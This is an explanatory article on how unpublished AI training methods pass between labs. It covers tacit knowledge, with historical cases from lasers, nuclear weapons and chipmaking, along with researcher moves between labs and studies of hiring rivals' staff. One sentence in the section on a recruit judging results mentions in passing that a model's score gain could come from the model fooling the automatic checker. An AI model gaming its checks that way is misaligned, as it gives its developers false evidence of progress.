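# How unpublished AI methods spread through researchers, conversation and public hints

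## What do frontier labs know that they do not publish?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. What it can build depends on its computing power, data and methods, and it usually keeps a good part of its methods secret. These methods are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold yearly gain in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Yet followers, the developers who reach a capability after a frontier lab has shown it, often catch up within months. Some work out the methods on their own. Others may hire people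 who know them, hear something at a conference, pick up a hint from a product launch or steal files. How well each route works depends on the kind of knowledge being passed on.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good example if we imagine the time before its inventors described it publicly. People compare pairs of a language model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a rival who learned the method early would have had no finished product to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The method could have reached a rival through a researcher who explained it to a friend at a party, an engineer who had built the system and changed employers,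 or a thief who copied the code. A rival might also have used the product, noticed that it had become much better at following instructions, and started guessing at the cause.

The friend at the party would have learned rather little, though. He would know that human comparisons can steer a model, but not what instructions to give the people making the comparisons, how many to buy, or how long to train before the model starts to exploit mistakes in the reward model and its answers get worse. The engineer would know much of this, including some things she had never thought to write down.

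### Four kinds of know-how

The smallest pieces of unpublished knowledge are ideas that fit in a sentence. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text for the computing power they used. A developer who heard this before publication could have used its computing power better in the next training run. Small ideas like this can be worth as much as large engineering systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, and they see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop thought that an insight as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

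A recipe, the full set of choices that produces a particular model, is much bigger. It includes the data mixture, which is the share of the training text that is code, mathematics or ordinary web pages, and the filters that remove junk. It also includes the hyperparameters, the numbers engineers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. For later training, the lab needs reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic checks, such as a programming problem with the tests a correct solution must pass. There are also infrastructure settings, such as how to divide the model among thousands of chips and how many digits of precision to keep in the arithmetic. Any one of these choices may be simple, but there are a great many of them, they depend on one another, and a custom training pipeline can run to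 tens of thousands of lines of code. That is too much to pass on in conversation, though a file can hold nearly all of it. The same recipe usually exists in the code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it.

Practised judgement is the ability to use a recipe when something goes wrong. Suppose that three weeks into a training run, the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, jumps. The cause could be a batch of corrupted text, a learning rate that is too high for this stage, a rounding problem in the low-precision arithmetic or a failing chip. The engineers can skip the suspect data, go back to a saved copy and lower the learning rate, or wait, since some jumps correct themselves. Each day they spend deciding ties up expensive hardware. Textbooks describe several remedies, including standard ones such as gradient clipping, which caps the size of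 any single update, but it is harder to learn from them which remedy suits a particular case. An engineer who has watched many runs fail will probably choose faster than one who has only read about them.

Negative knowledge is knowing which approaches a lab tried and abandoned. If a team tests a dozen ways of rewarding a model for sound reasoning and keeps one, the final code contains only that one. Testing the other eleven may have cost far more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, and said this excluded its earlier research and its trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with an outside estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total hardware spending. The hardware also served other models and purposes, so the difference doesn't measure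 what DeepSeek spent on failed experiments. Still, the cost of a successful final run is clearly a poor guide to the cost of the research that led to it.

Much negative knowledge can be passed on in seconds, as in "We tried that and it didn't work." But the listener has to ask about the right thing and then decide whether the approach was bad or the attempt was clumsy.

### What written instructions leave out

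The idea that some skills are hard to write down is much older than AI. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder uses but has not written down, and may be unable to write down in full. Polanyi thought that people know more than they can tell. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which a parent who rides well still cannot teach a child just by handing over a page of instructions.

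Collins had already studied how a piece of tacit knowledge moved between laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days, so neither money nor scale prevented other laboratories from copying it.

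In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each one for the names of others, then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. None of the checks turned up a laboratory he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories the technique had come from. The case suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory's laser worked.

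Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins counted twelve such links. Four involved someone moving for a longer period, such as a visiting fellow or a student. The other eight relied on visits and telephone calls, so personal contact mattered in more cases than changes of employer did. The contact also had to be with the right person. Physicists described two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both failed.

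Some physicists withheld details deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that researchers publish enough to prove their achievement but too little for anyone to repeat it. Other physicists let visitors look round and answered their questions, but volunteered nothing. One said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

The other difficulties were innocent, and they bear more directly on tacit knowledge. Even the people with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought insignificant, and a Canadian physicist spotted this only because of his earlier experience. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one recipient could not manage.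 Yet another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The struggling laboratory lacked a piece of negative knowledge, that the precision was unnecessary. Collins estimated that co-operation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Collins studied only a dozen laboratories and one laser, and he thought the field was unusually well suited to his argument because it was new and experimental. His study therefore shows that the effect exists, but not how large it usually is. He also acknowledged that someone might reinvent the laser without help. Two European laboratories were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version.

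### Copying a bomb and copying a model

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons, so if the work stopped for long enough, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb in part. The book version, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but could not because, he said, it was "too dynamic." By one account, a newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful.

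The history of the atomic bomb's spread supports the same conclusion. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it but needed four years from receiving the material, slightly longer than the original American project, because it had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments. Britain needed five years, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some of them helped compile a manual from memory. They had not covered every part of the work. For instance, none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. A group of experienced recruits brings knowledge of only the parts of a project that its members worked on.

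MacKenzie concedes that these durations should be given somewhat less weight. They include the time each country spent producing plutonium or uranium, which has little to do with design skill. Many of the designers were also arguing against a nuclear test ban when they stressed how much depended on experienced judgement.

The comparison with AI holds best for the largest training runs. Weapons designers complained that a nuclear test gave them an "integrated result", a combined outcome that several different theories could explain equally well. The final scores of a large model likewise result from hundreds of choices at once. No lab can afford to repeat the run with each choice reversed in turn, so its staff rely on judgement about which choices mattered. The comparison also holds for the value of an existence proof, a public demonstration that something is possible that doesn't reveal the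 method. Britain's 1952 test helped to convince France that a bomb was within its reach, much as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave other developers a target.

The comparison is weak in other respects. Someone has to machine and assemble a bomb, so two weapons made from the same drawings may behave differently, whereas code can be copied exactly. A stolen training program, along with the data and similar hardware, would bring a rival much closer to the original result than Fuchs's diagram brought the Soviet team, although the thief might still have to adapt software written for another company's machines. A follower can also try an idea on a small model in a day or so, while a weapons programme has no cheap substitute for a full test that it can run often. Much AI knowledge is also already explicit, since researchers have described the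 transformer, RLHF and the main techniques for training across many chips in open papers, often with working code.

Free software libraries take this further, because they contain solutions that earlier engineers had to find by trial and error. MacKenzie uses "black boxes" to mean technology that people can buy and use without the skill that went into it, but doubts that it removes the need for skilled people. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and weapons-related computer programs from abroad but still had no bomb after some fifteen years, partly because it lacked skilled staff and partly because an Israeli air raid hit its reactor. Followers in AI are much less likely to lack skilled staff, since universities, cloud companies and developers of open models all employ people who have trained large models. These followers need months where weapons programmes needed years, which could be because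 AI requires less tacit skill or because they already have most of it. The historical comparison fits both explanations equally well.

### What the labs leave out of their reports

How much knowledge of AI stays explicit depends on what the labs keep publishing, and several signs suggest they now publish less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI developers disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. They disclosed least about their training data, their training computation, and how their models are used and what impact they have after release. The drop probably exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also covers topics, such as monitoring after release, that would do little to help a rival build a similar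 model.

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released its flagship Llama 4 without a technical report, and Google was so late with the report and model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took the matter up. Among the six companies included in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top two places, so the decline in transparency is not uniform. Some of the secrecy is also not new, since companies scored badly on training data in every edition.

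The published record falls furthest short of what a follower would want on training data and training computation, because these are central parts of the recipe. Technical reports normally describe the run that worked, so they were never likely to include much about judgement or what failed. A lab that stops issuing reports therefore withholds ideas and parts of recipes that it would once have published, but this changes little about the knowledge that only its staff can pass on.

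Nobody has measured how much knowledge each channel carries in AI, so the entries in the table are inferences. Those about judgement are based on the laser and bomb cases, and the rest are based on the amount of knowledge involved and where a lab keeps it.

| Know-how | A hire | A conversation | A public hint | A stolen file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An idea that fits in a sentence | Carries it at once | Carries it in minutes | Often enough to start a search in the right direction | Carries it, if the thief can pick it out |
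| A recipe | Carries the parts the person worked on, with gaps in the exact numbers | Carries single settings | Carries almost none of it | The best carrier, though the rival may have to adapt it |
| Practised judgement | The best carrier, if the person has done the work | Can solve one specific problem, often after several calls | Carries none | Carries little beyond notes on past failures |
| Negative knowledge | Carries what the person saw fail | Carries it well when the listener knows what to ask | Shows that one result is possible and leaves the dead ends hidden | Carries it in experiment logs, seldom in the final code |

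## What does a lab gain by hiring from a rival?

Hiring is the easiest of these channels to watch, because researchers usually announce their moves and reporters write about them. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, a tally that software compiled from press reports, lists 50 moves between seven labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 26 happened in June and July 2025, when Meta was assembling a new superintelligence unit. Over the whole period, Meta gained 10 people from Google DeepMind and 14 from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, whom it later named the unit's chief scientist.

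A year later, the most prominent departures were from Google. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, was leaving for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic in the same week of June. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

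Some researchers left within months of being hired. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI in January 2026. By the end of August, Zoph had joined Google DeepMind and Metz had joined Meta. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's recruits also left soon after they arrived, some of them for OpenAI. Labs also hire product staff from rivals. Cat Wu, who ran the product side of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, left at the end of October 2026. Within days she joined OpenAI, which sells the competing tool Codex, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026).

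### Counting the moves

There is no reliable count of how many people have moved between labs. Keenable's table has 51 rows, but one records a new job title rather than a move, which leaves 50 moves by 48 people. Fourteen of those moves were from OpenAI to Meta. Journalists also favour famous people and large hiring campaigns, so an engineer who quietly changes labs will probably never appear in press reports.

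*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives much broader figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information it compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a non-technical or customer-facing job, so it would not have counted Wu. It may also have missed people about whom little is public.

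By Zeki's figures, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left in 2025, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, but it was still gaining staff.

Fast growth pushes these ratios up, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that staff are more loyal. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers and each lose 10 in a year, so their staff are equally likely to leave. The first grows by 27% a year, which is Zeki's figure for DeepMind since 2022, so it has to hire 37 people and its ratio is 3.7. The second grows by 152%, Zeki's figure for Anthropic, so it has to hire 162 people and its ratio is 16.2. The fall in DeepMind's ratio is better evidence of loyalty than the gap between companies, although slower hiring could account for part of the fall.

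DeepMind may have gained more specialists than it lost in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, although Nolan describes a net loss in these areas. Nolan's reason is that 19.2% of the people who left in the past year specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined, but the two groups are different sizes. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 specialists and lost about 19 for every 100 departures. The specialists it lost may still have been more experienced, which these percentages don't measure.

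The two sources also differ on where people go. Zeki found that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Keenable lists ten moves from DeepMind to Meta and six to Anthropic. The difference in period could explain this, since Keenable's covers all of Meta's hiring campaign in summer 2025 and Zeki's starts after most of it. The direction of the flow has changed within about a year, so a lab that gains know-how by hiring from rivals may soon lose its own the same way.

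### What a recruit can contribute

An engineer who joins a rival after two years of reinforcement learning work at one lab may use her general skill and experience in the new job, but she may not bring files or reveal her old employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The line between her skill and those secrets is often hard to draw, and xAI has accused former employees of crossing it. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 remark that legal rights form only a partial barrier here, because it is so difficult to define an item of information sharply and distinguish it from similar ones.

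A new hire's first contribution is likely to be advice about which research to pursue. Her team might have eight proposals for large experiments and enough computing power for two. She can say which two she would run without describing anything her former employer built. Axios lists judgement about which ideas to pursue as one reason the most sought-after researchers are worth more than their papers and code.

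She also knows about approaches that failed. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to solve a problem, only one works, and the team doesn't know which. Trying them one at a time takes 5.5 attempts on average. If the recruit has seen six of them fail, four remain and the average falls to 2.5. At three weeks per attempt, she saves the team an average of nine weeks. A lab with enough hardware to test all ten at once would save computing power rather than time.

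What failed at a recruit's old lab may work at her new one, for example on a larger model with better data. If she is too sure of what she saw, she can steer her new team away from the right answer. Under American law, a detailed record of failed experiments can also be a trade secret, so she shouldn't repeat one to her new employer. But her former employer would find it very hard to discover that she had merely shown little enthusiasm for a proposal, and even harder to prove that this was unlawful.

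Once experiments are running, the new hire can help judge the results. Suppose a change in the training method raises a small model's score on a mathematics test by two points. The gain could be due to chance, it could vanish in a larger model, or the model could have found a way to fool the automatic checker. If she has seen each of these happen, she will have a good idea of which to rule out first. This judgment is probably her most lasting contribution, since it applies to methods that neither lab has invented yet.

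A product manager can also bring unpublished knowledge. In her farewell message, Wu described how Claude Code's users at first approved every permission by hand and now mostly trust the tool to approve them automatically. Anyone at OpenAI could read that without hiring her, but she presumably also knows which product changes made users comfortable with automatic approval and which ones they disliked.

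Finally, a recruit knows who else is good. She may have seen which of her former colleagues found bugs that nobody else could, which an outside recruiter couldn't learn from a paper's author list. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him to Anthropic soon after he left. Information can also reach a recruit's old lab through her friendships there. Singh and Agrawal point to earlier research suggesting that a firm can learn from its former employees' new employers, so the old employer's loss may be a little smaller than it looks.

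### Why one person carries only part of a method

The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 authors. By Zeki's count, 13 of them have left DeepMind, though they did not all go to the same place. DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. DeepMind still had the code, but most of the people who wrote it were no longer working on it together.

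Building a large language model involves a similar division of labour. One group filters the training text, another keeps the chips working together and a third builds the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. An engineer from the third group knows how those tasks were designed and roughly what she needed from the other two. She may have used the data pipeline every day without knowing why its filters were set as they were. Some labs deliberately widen these gaps by compartmentalising information, so that each employee sees only what the job requires.

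Even the parts she knows well may not work at her new lab. A learning rate that suited her old lab's model may be wrong for one with a different design or data mixture. She may also have relied on internal software that would take her new colleagues months to rebuild, though it would help them to know that such a tool existed and was worth building.

A lab can fill some of the gaps by hiring several people from the same team, which may be part of the appeal of recruiting as Meta did. How much this helps depends on whether the hires had worked together. Fourteen people from OpenAI could be a group that had trained models together, or they could each have worked with different colleagues, and public job titles don't usually show which. Even the British group that returned from Los Alamos had gaps in its knowledge.

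### What researchers have measured in other industries

Economists and management researchers have studied hiring between rivals for decades, mainly with patents. A patent names its inventor and usually the company that owns it. If an engineer files patents for one company and later for another, a researcher can infer that he changed jobs. A patent also cites earlier patents, so the researcher can estimate how much the new employer builds on the engineer's earlier inventions by counting how often its patents cite them.

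Almeida and Kogut (1999) used patents to study engineers in the semiconductor industry. According to Singh and Agrawal's summary, the study found that knowledge flows were more local in regions where people moved more often between local firms. Silicon Valley was an extreme case. Singh and Agrawal cite the regional economist AnnaLee Saxenian, who put average annual staff turnover in its electronics firms above 35% during the 1970s, and as high as 59% in small ones.

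Almeida's doctoral thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that knowledge of how to design chips spread locally, but knowledge of how to manufacture them showed no such pattern. This difference may matter for AI. One explanation is that manufacturing skill depends on a particular factory and its staff, much as skill in training a model depends partly on a lab's own hardware and software. Another possibility is that manufacturing knowledge travelled just as easily over long distances, since the finding concerns only where knowledge spread.

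These comparisons between regions don't show what makes an individual hire useful. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied patents by engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. A move was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas. An essay in *External Knowledge Sourcing and Firm Innovation*, using Danish data, similarly found that firms that recruited research staff with more distant knowledge tended to innovate more in areas that were new to them.

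A frontier lab that hires a language-model specialist from another frontier lab meets few of these conditions, because the recruit works on the company's central product, in a field where it already has many experts. If the results carry over, a company that is new to training large models should learn more from such a recruit than an established lab would. They may not carry over fully, because two AI labs can have similar expertise even when one knows an unpublished method that the other doesn't. A measure of technical distance based on patent categories would not detect that difference.

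### How far a recruit's ideas spread

Companies recruit people whose work they already find useful and would probably have cited anyway. So if a company cites a recruit's old patents more often than similar patents by other people, the hire may not be the reason. Singh and Agrawal dealt with this by comparing citations before and after the move.

The researchers took single-inventor American patents applied for between 1981 and 1990 and found 3,976 whose inventor later moved to another firm. They paired each with a patent from the same year and technical category whose inventor had not moved. Then they counted how many times a year the hiring firm cited each patent.

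| Average citations per patent per year, by the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The second row shows how much the firm's interest in that kind of technology grew in general. Subtracting it from the first gives 0.0256 − 0.0010 = 0.0246, the part of the increase that coincides with hiring the inventor. This method is called difference-in-differences. A fuller version, which also allows for lasting differences between individual patents, put the increase at 0.0283 citations a year, or 202% of the earlier rate. The published version, Singh and Agrawal (2011), gives 219%.

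Comparing citations only after the move would have made the effect of hiring look much larger, because recruits' patents then received 484% more citations than the comparison patents. Citations are also rare, which is easy to miss when the results are given as percentages. An extra 0.0283 citations a year amounts to one more citation per patent about every 35 years. Low counts are expected because the study counts citations by one firm to one patent, but they do mean that in most cases the firm never cited the recruit's earlier patent.

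More surprisingly, nearly half of the increase in the firm's use of the recruit's ideas came from the recruit continuing his own work. Singh and Agrawal found this in a second, more closely matched sample of 2,543 pairs, in which the two groups had been cited at nearly the same rate before the move. When they left out the recruit's own later patents, only 54% of the increase in citations remained. Leaving out patents by his previous co-inventors as well reduced this to 32%, the share that came from people outside his immediate circle.

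For at least eight years after he arrived, the recruit still accounted for more than a third of the citations to his earlier inventions. This suggests that his colleagues did not absorb his knowledge within a year or two and then carry on without him.

This is a reason to doubt that a lab permanently acquires a rival's methods when it hires someone who leaves within the year. If AI labs are anything like these firms, much of what Zoph and Metz brought to OpenAI in January 2026 was already leaving OpenAI by the summer. AI labs may well absorb ideas faster, since their staff share code and run experiments in days. A one-sentence idea can be passed on in one meeting, but practised judgement is more likely to leave with the person.

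Singh and Agrawal write that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas rather than causes it, because a firm might recruit an inventor just as it was turning to his field for other reasons. Their closer matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also studied only people whom firms had chosen to hire, who are not typical. *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010) found that the quality of an IBM inventor's work was among the factors that affected the chance of leaving for another firm. A lab that already employs the most valuable researchers shouldn't expect the same benefit from its next hundred recruits.

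### Do patent citations measure know-how?

Inventors do not cite everything they use. They also cite some work they have not used, to clarify a claim or avoid a lawsuit, and patent examiners add many other citations. Singh and Agrawal accept this but note that earlier studies found that citations correlate fairly well with actual knowledge flow in large samples. An inventor who continues his own work may also cite his own patents out of habit, which would exaggerate his share of the total.

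A more basic problem is that patent citations cannot record the transfer of AI methods that a company kept out of its patents because they were valuable. Patents are public, so when a firm starts to cite a recruit's old patents, it is using an invention that its engineers could have read about before he came. Hiring him may have drawn their attention to it or supplied the tacit knowledge needed to make it work, but the central idea was never secret.

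Patent data also reveal very little about the other contributions described above. An engineer gets no patent for persuading her colleagues to abandon a bad experiment, or for recognising a failing chip in ten minutes. Singh and Agrawal could follow only people who obtained patents at both firms, so they missed anyone who moved into management and spent the rest of a career teaching others. Their finding is about the use of a particular invention, so it doesn't show that colleagues learn only a third of what a recruit has to offer. General skill could spread more or less widely.

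One good study that doesn't use patents is Stoyanov and Zubanov's *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), which linked records of Danish manufacturing firms to records of their workers. According to the World Bank's *The impact of hiring workers from more productive firms*, the company data covered 173,000 firm-years from 1995 to 2007, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. The data included sales, energy and materials, and capital, so Stoyanov and Zubanov could estimate how much each firm produced from the resources it used. They asked whether a firm became more productive after hiring people from firms more productive than itself.

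The gain from hiring workers from a better firm was equivalent to 0.35% a year for an average firm. It appeared one year after hiring and lasted for several years. It was larger when the new workers were more educated, more skilled or had spent longer with their previous employer. We would expect this pattern if people carry useful knowledge between workplaces, since those who had spent longer at the better firm would have had more time to learn how it worked.

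Unlike patent citations, this measure can pick up any sort of useful knowledge, including knowledge that nobody wrote down, but it can't show what the knowledge was. Stoyanov and Zubanov also discuss explanations for the gain other than knowledge spillovers, which are benefits a firm gets from another firm's knowledge without fully paying for it. A firm that is about to improve might also find it easier to attract people from successful competitors. Still, the patent studies and the Danish study have few flaws in common, and both find that the hiring firm benefits.

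The Danish figure is small because it describes ordinary hiring at an average manufacturer, so it shouldn't be scaled up to forecast the gain for a lab that recruits dozens of specialists at once. How the gain is divided is perhaps a more useful comparison. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2014), in *The distribution of the gains from spillovers through worker mobility*, put the resulting gain in output at 0.1% a year. About two-thirds of it became extra profit for the hiring firm, about a quarter went to its existing workers in higher wages, and roughly a twelfth was left for the people who brought the knowledge.

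Well-known AI researchers are unlikely to accept a twelfth. Singh and Agrawal argue that a recruit who remains the main user of his own ideas has strong bargaining power, and the price Google paid for Shazeer and part of his team suggests that AI researchers know this. A lab could gain a great deal of know-how from a hire but make little profit on it, because it would have paid the recruit most of the value in advance. That matters to the lab's shareholders, but the knowledge still reaches the hiring lab.

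### What Meta's recruitment can and cannot show

Meta's campaign is the closest thing AI has to a large experiment in hiring from rivals. It showed that a rich company can gather a large group of experienced researchers in a couple of months, but may then have trouble keeping them. Meta has since introduced a new line of models called Muse, but there is no way to tell from the public record whether the recruits made those models better.

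The effect of Meta's hiring is hard to separate from the effects of other changes it made. Meta offered the recruits vast computing resources as well as high pay, and it put the new unit under a new leader, Alexandr Wang. More computing power would have improved its models even if its staff had stayed the same. Singh and Agrawal had the same problem with ordinary firms, because a company that decides to catch up in some area will hire experts in it and take several other steps at the same time.

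The methods available to everyone also improved in the meantime. At the pace of algorithmic progress that RAND cites, a lab that kept up with the rest of the field would have a considerably better model a year later. Some of that progress would have reached Meta through open papers, and some through its existing staff. An outsider who compares models from before and after the campaign can't separate the recruits' contribution from everything else that changed.

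A poor result wouldn't be conclusive either. The recruits might have brought excellent knowledge but left before their colleagues learned it, or their arrival might have disrupted teams that were working well. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and long collaboration, and that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the remaining employees. The resulting model would reflect both the harm from such disruption and the benefit of the recruits' ideas.

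A company's latest release can be a misleading guide to how much it lost when researchers left. In late October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #192*, reported that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model that came top of a newly revised benchmark index but that outsiders could not yet use. The announcement came four months after Shazeer and Jumper left and two months after several other senior researchers did. Their departures may still have harmed Google, because they could have done much of the work on Carbon before they went, and their code and notes would have stayed behind. Any harm may not be visible until a later model.

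Meta itself could learn much more, and fairly cheaply. It could list the changes to its training methods that recruits proposed in their first six months. For each change, it could then train two small models, one with the change and one without, to estimate how much computation the idea saved. The estimate would leave out the value of the recruits' good judgement and their knowledge of abandoned experiments. It also would not show how soon Meta's existing staff would have found the same ideas, so Meta could ask them to write down their research plans before the recruits arrive and later check which of the recruits' ideas were already there.

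## How much know-how crosses borders with researchers?

The best-documented case of one person taking advanced know-how to foreign rivals comes from chipmaking. Liang Mong-song spent nearly 20 years at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. He was a key figure in its work on the FinFET, a transistor whose gate touches a raised fin of silicon on three sides, so that less current leaks through when the transistor is off. Liang left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion to head all its research and development, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*.

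He joined Samsung's chip division in July 2011 and became its chief technology officer, but he may have started helping the company earlier. DV Hardware reported that, while a non-compete clause still barred him from joining a rival, he taught students one three-hour class and spent the rest of his time teaching Samsung employees.

TSMC sued Liang in Taiwan. In May 2014 the Intellectual Property Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and in August 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the ban in a final ruling. He also could not disclose TSMC's trade secrets or information about its research staff, whom Samsung might have tried to recruit, according to the law firm TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). Liang had argued that a ban violated his right to work. The Supreme Court thought that letting him work for Samsung would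 severely damage TSMC's ability to compete, according to Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive*.

Besides Liang's job title, the courts had outside experts' comparison of TSMC's and Samsung's main manufacturing processes, according to 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business*. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* says the Supreme Court saw evidence that the two firms' chips had become extremely similar between the 65-nanometre generation and the 14- and 16-nanometre one. PhoneArena's headline overstates the ruling, because Samsung was not a defendant, as Cult of Mac's *Court slaps spy who helped Samsung win Apple chip orders* noted. A ruling that Liang disclosed secrets also doesn't show how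 much time they saved.

After Liang arrived, Samsung beat TSMC to the 14/16-nanometre generation and won a large share of the orders for the iPhone's A9 processor. In January 2015 the brokerage CLSA expected TSMC's delay to cost it more than $1 billion in business from Apple. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in 2019, and by 2023 it was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones, although export controls kept it from buying the most advanced lithography machines.

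Samsung and then SMIC made rapid progress after hiring Liang, which is better evidence than one success would be. But for both, as for Meta, hiring was only one part of an expensive effort to catch up. Samsung had its own experienced engineers, had developed earlier processes jointly with IBM, and bought machines from the same suppliers as TSMC, which could explain some of the resemblance between their chips. SMIC had state funding, imported equipment and other recruits from Taiwan. No comparable company did all this without Liang, so his contribution is impossible to isolate.

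He was also an unusually valuable recruit. Both companies let him choose the direction of research and lead a large staff, which few people who change jobs can do. Even so, Samsung took about four years from his arrival to reach the A9.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

The most detailed data on a single AI company's staff are about DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free research catalogue, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex lists the institutions named on each person's publications, which gives a rough history of where they have worked or studied. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 201 of the 223. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

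| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors had apparently never worked or studied outside China. Of the 49 with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. The 31 people who signed all five papers, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, had more experience abroad. Half of the 28 with usable records had a foreign affiliation, and in the update only ten of the team's 31 members had spent their whole careers in China.

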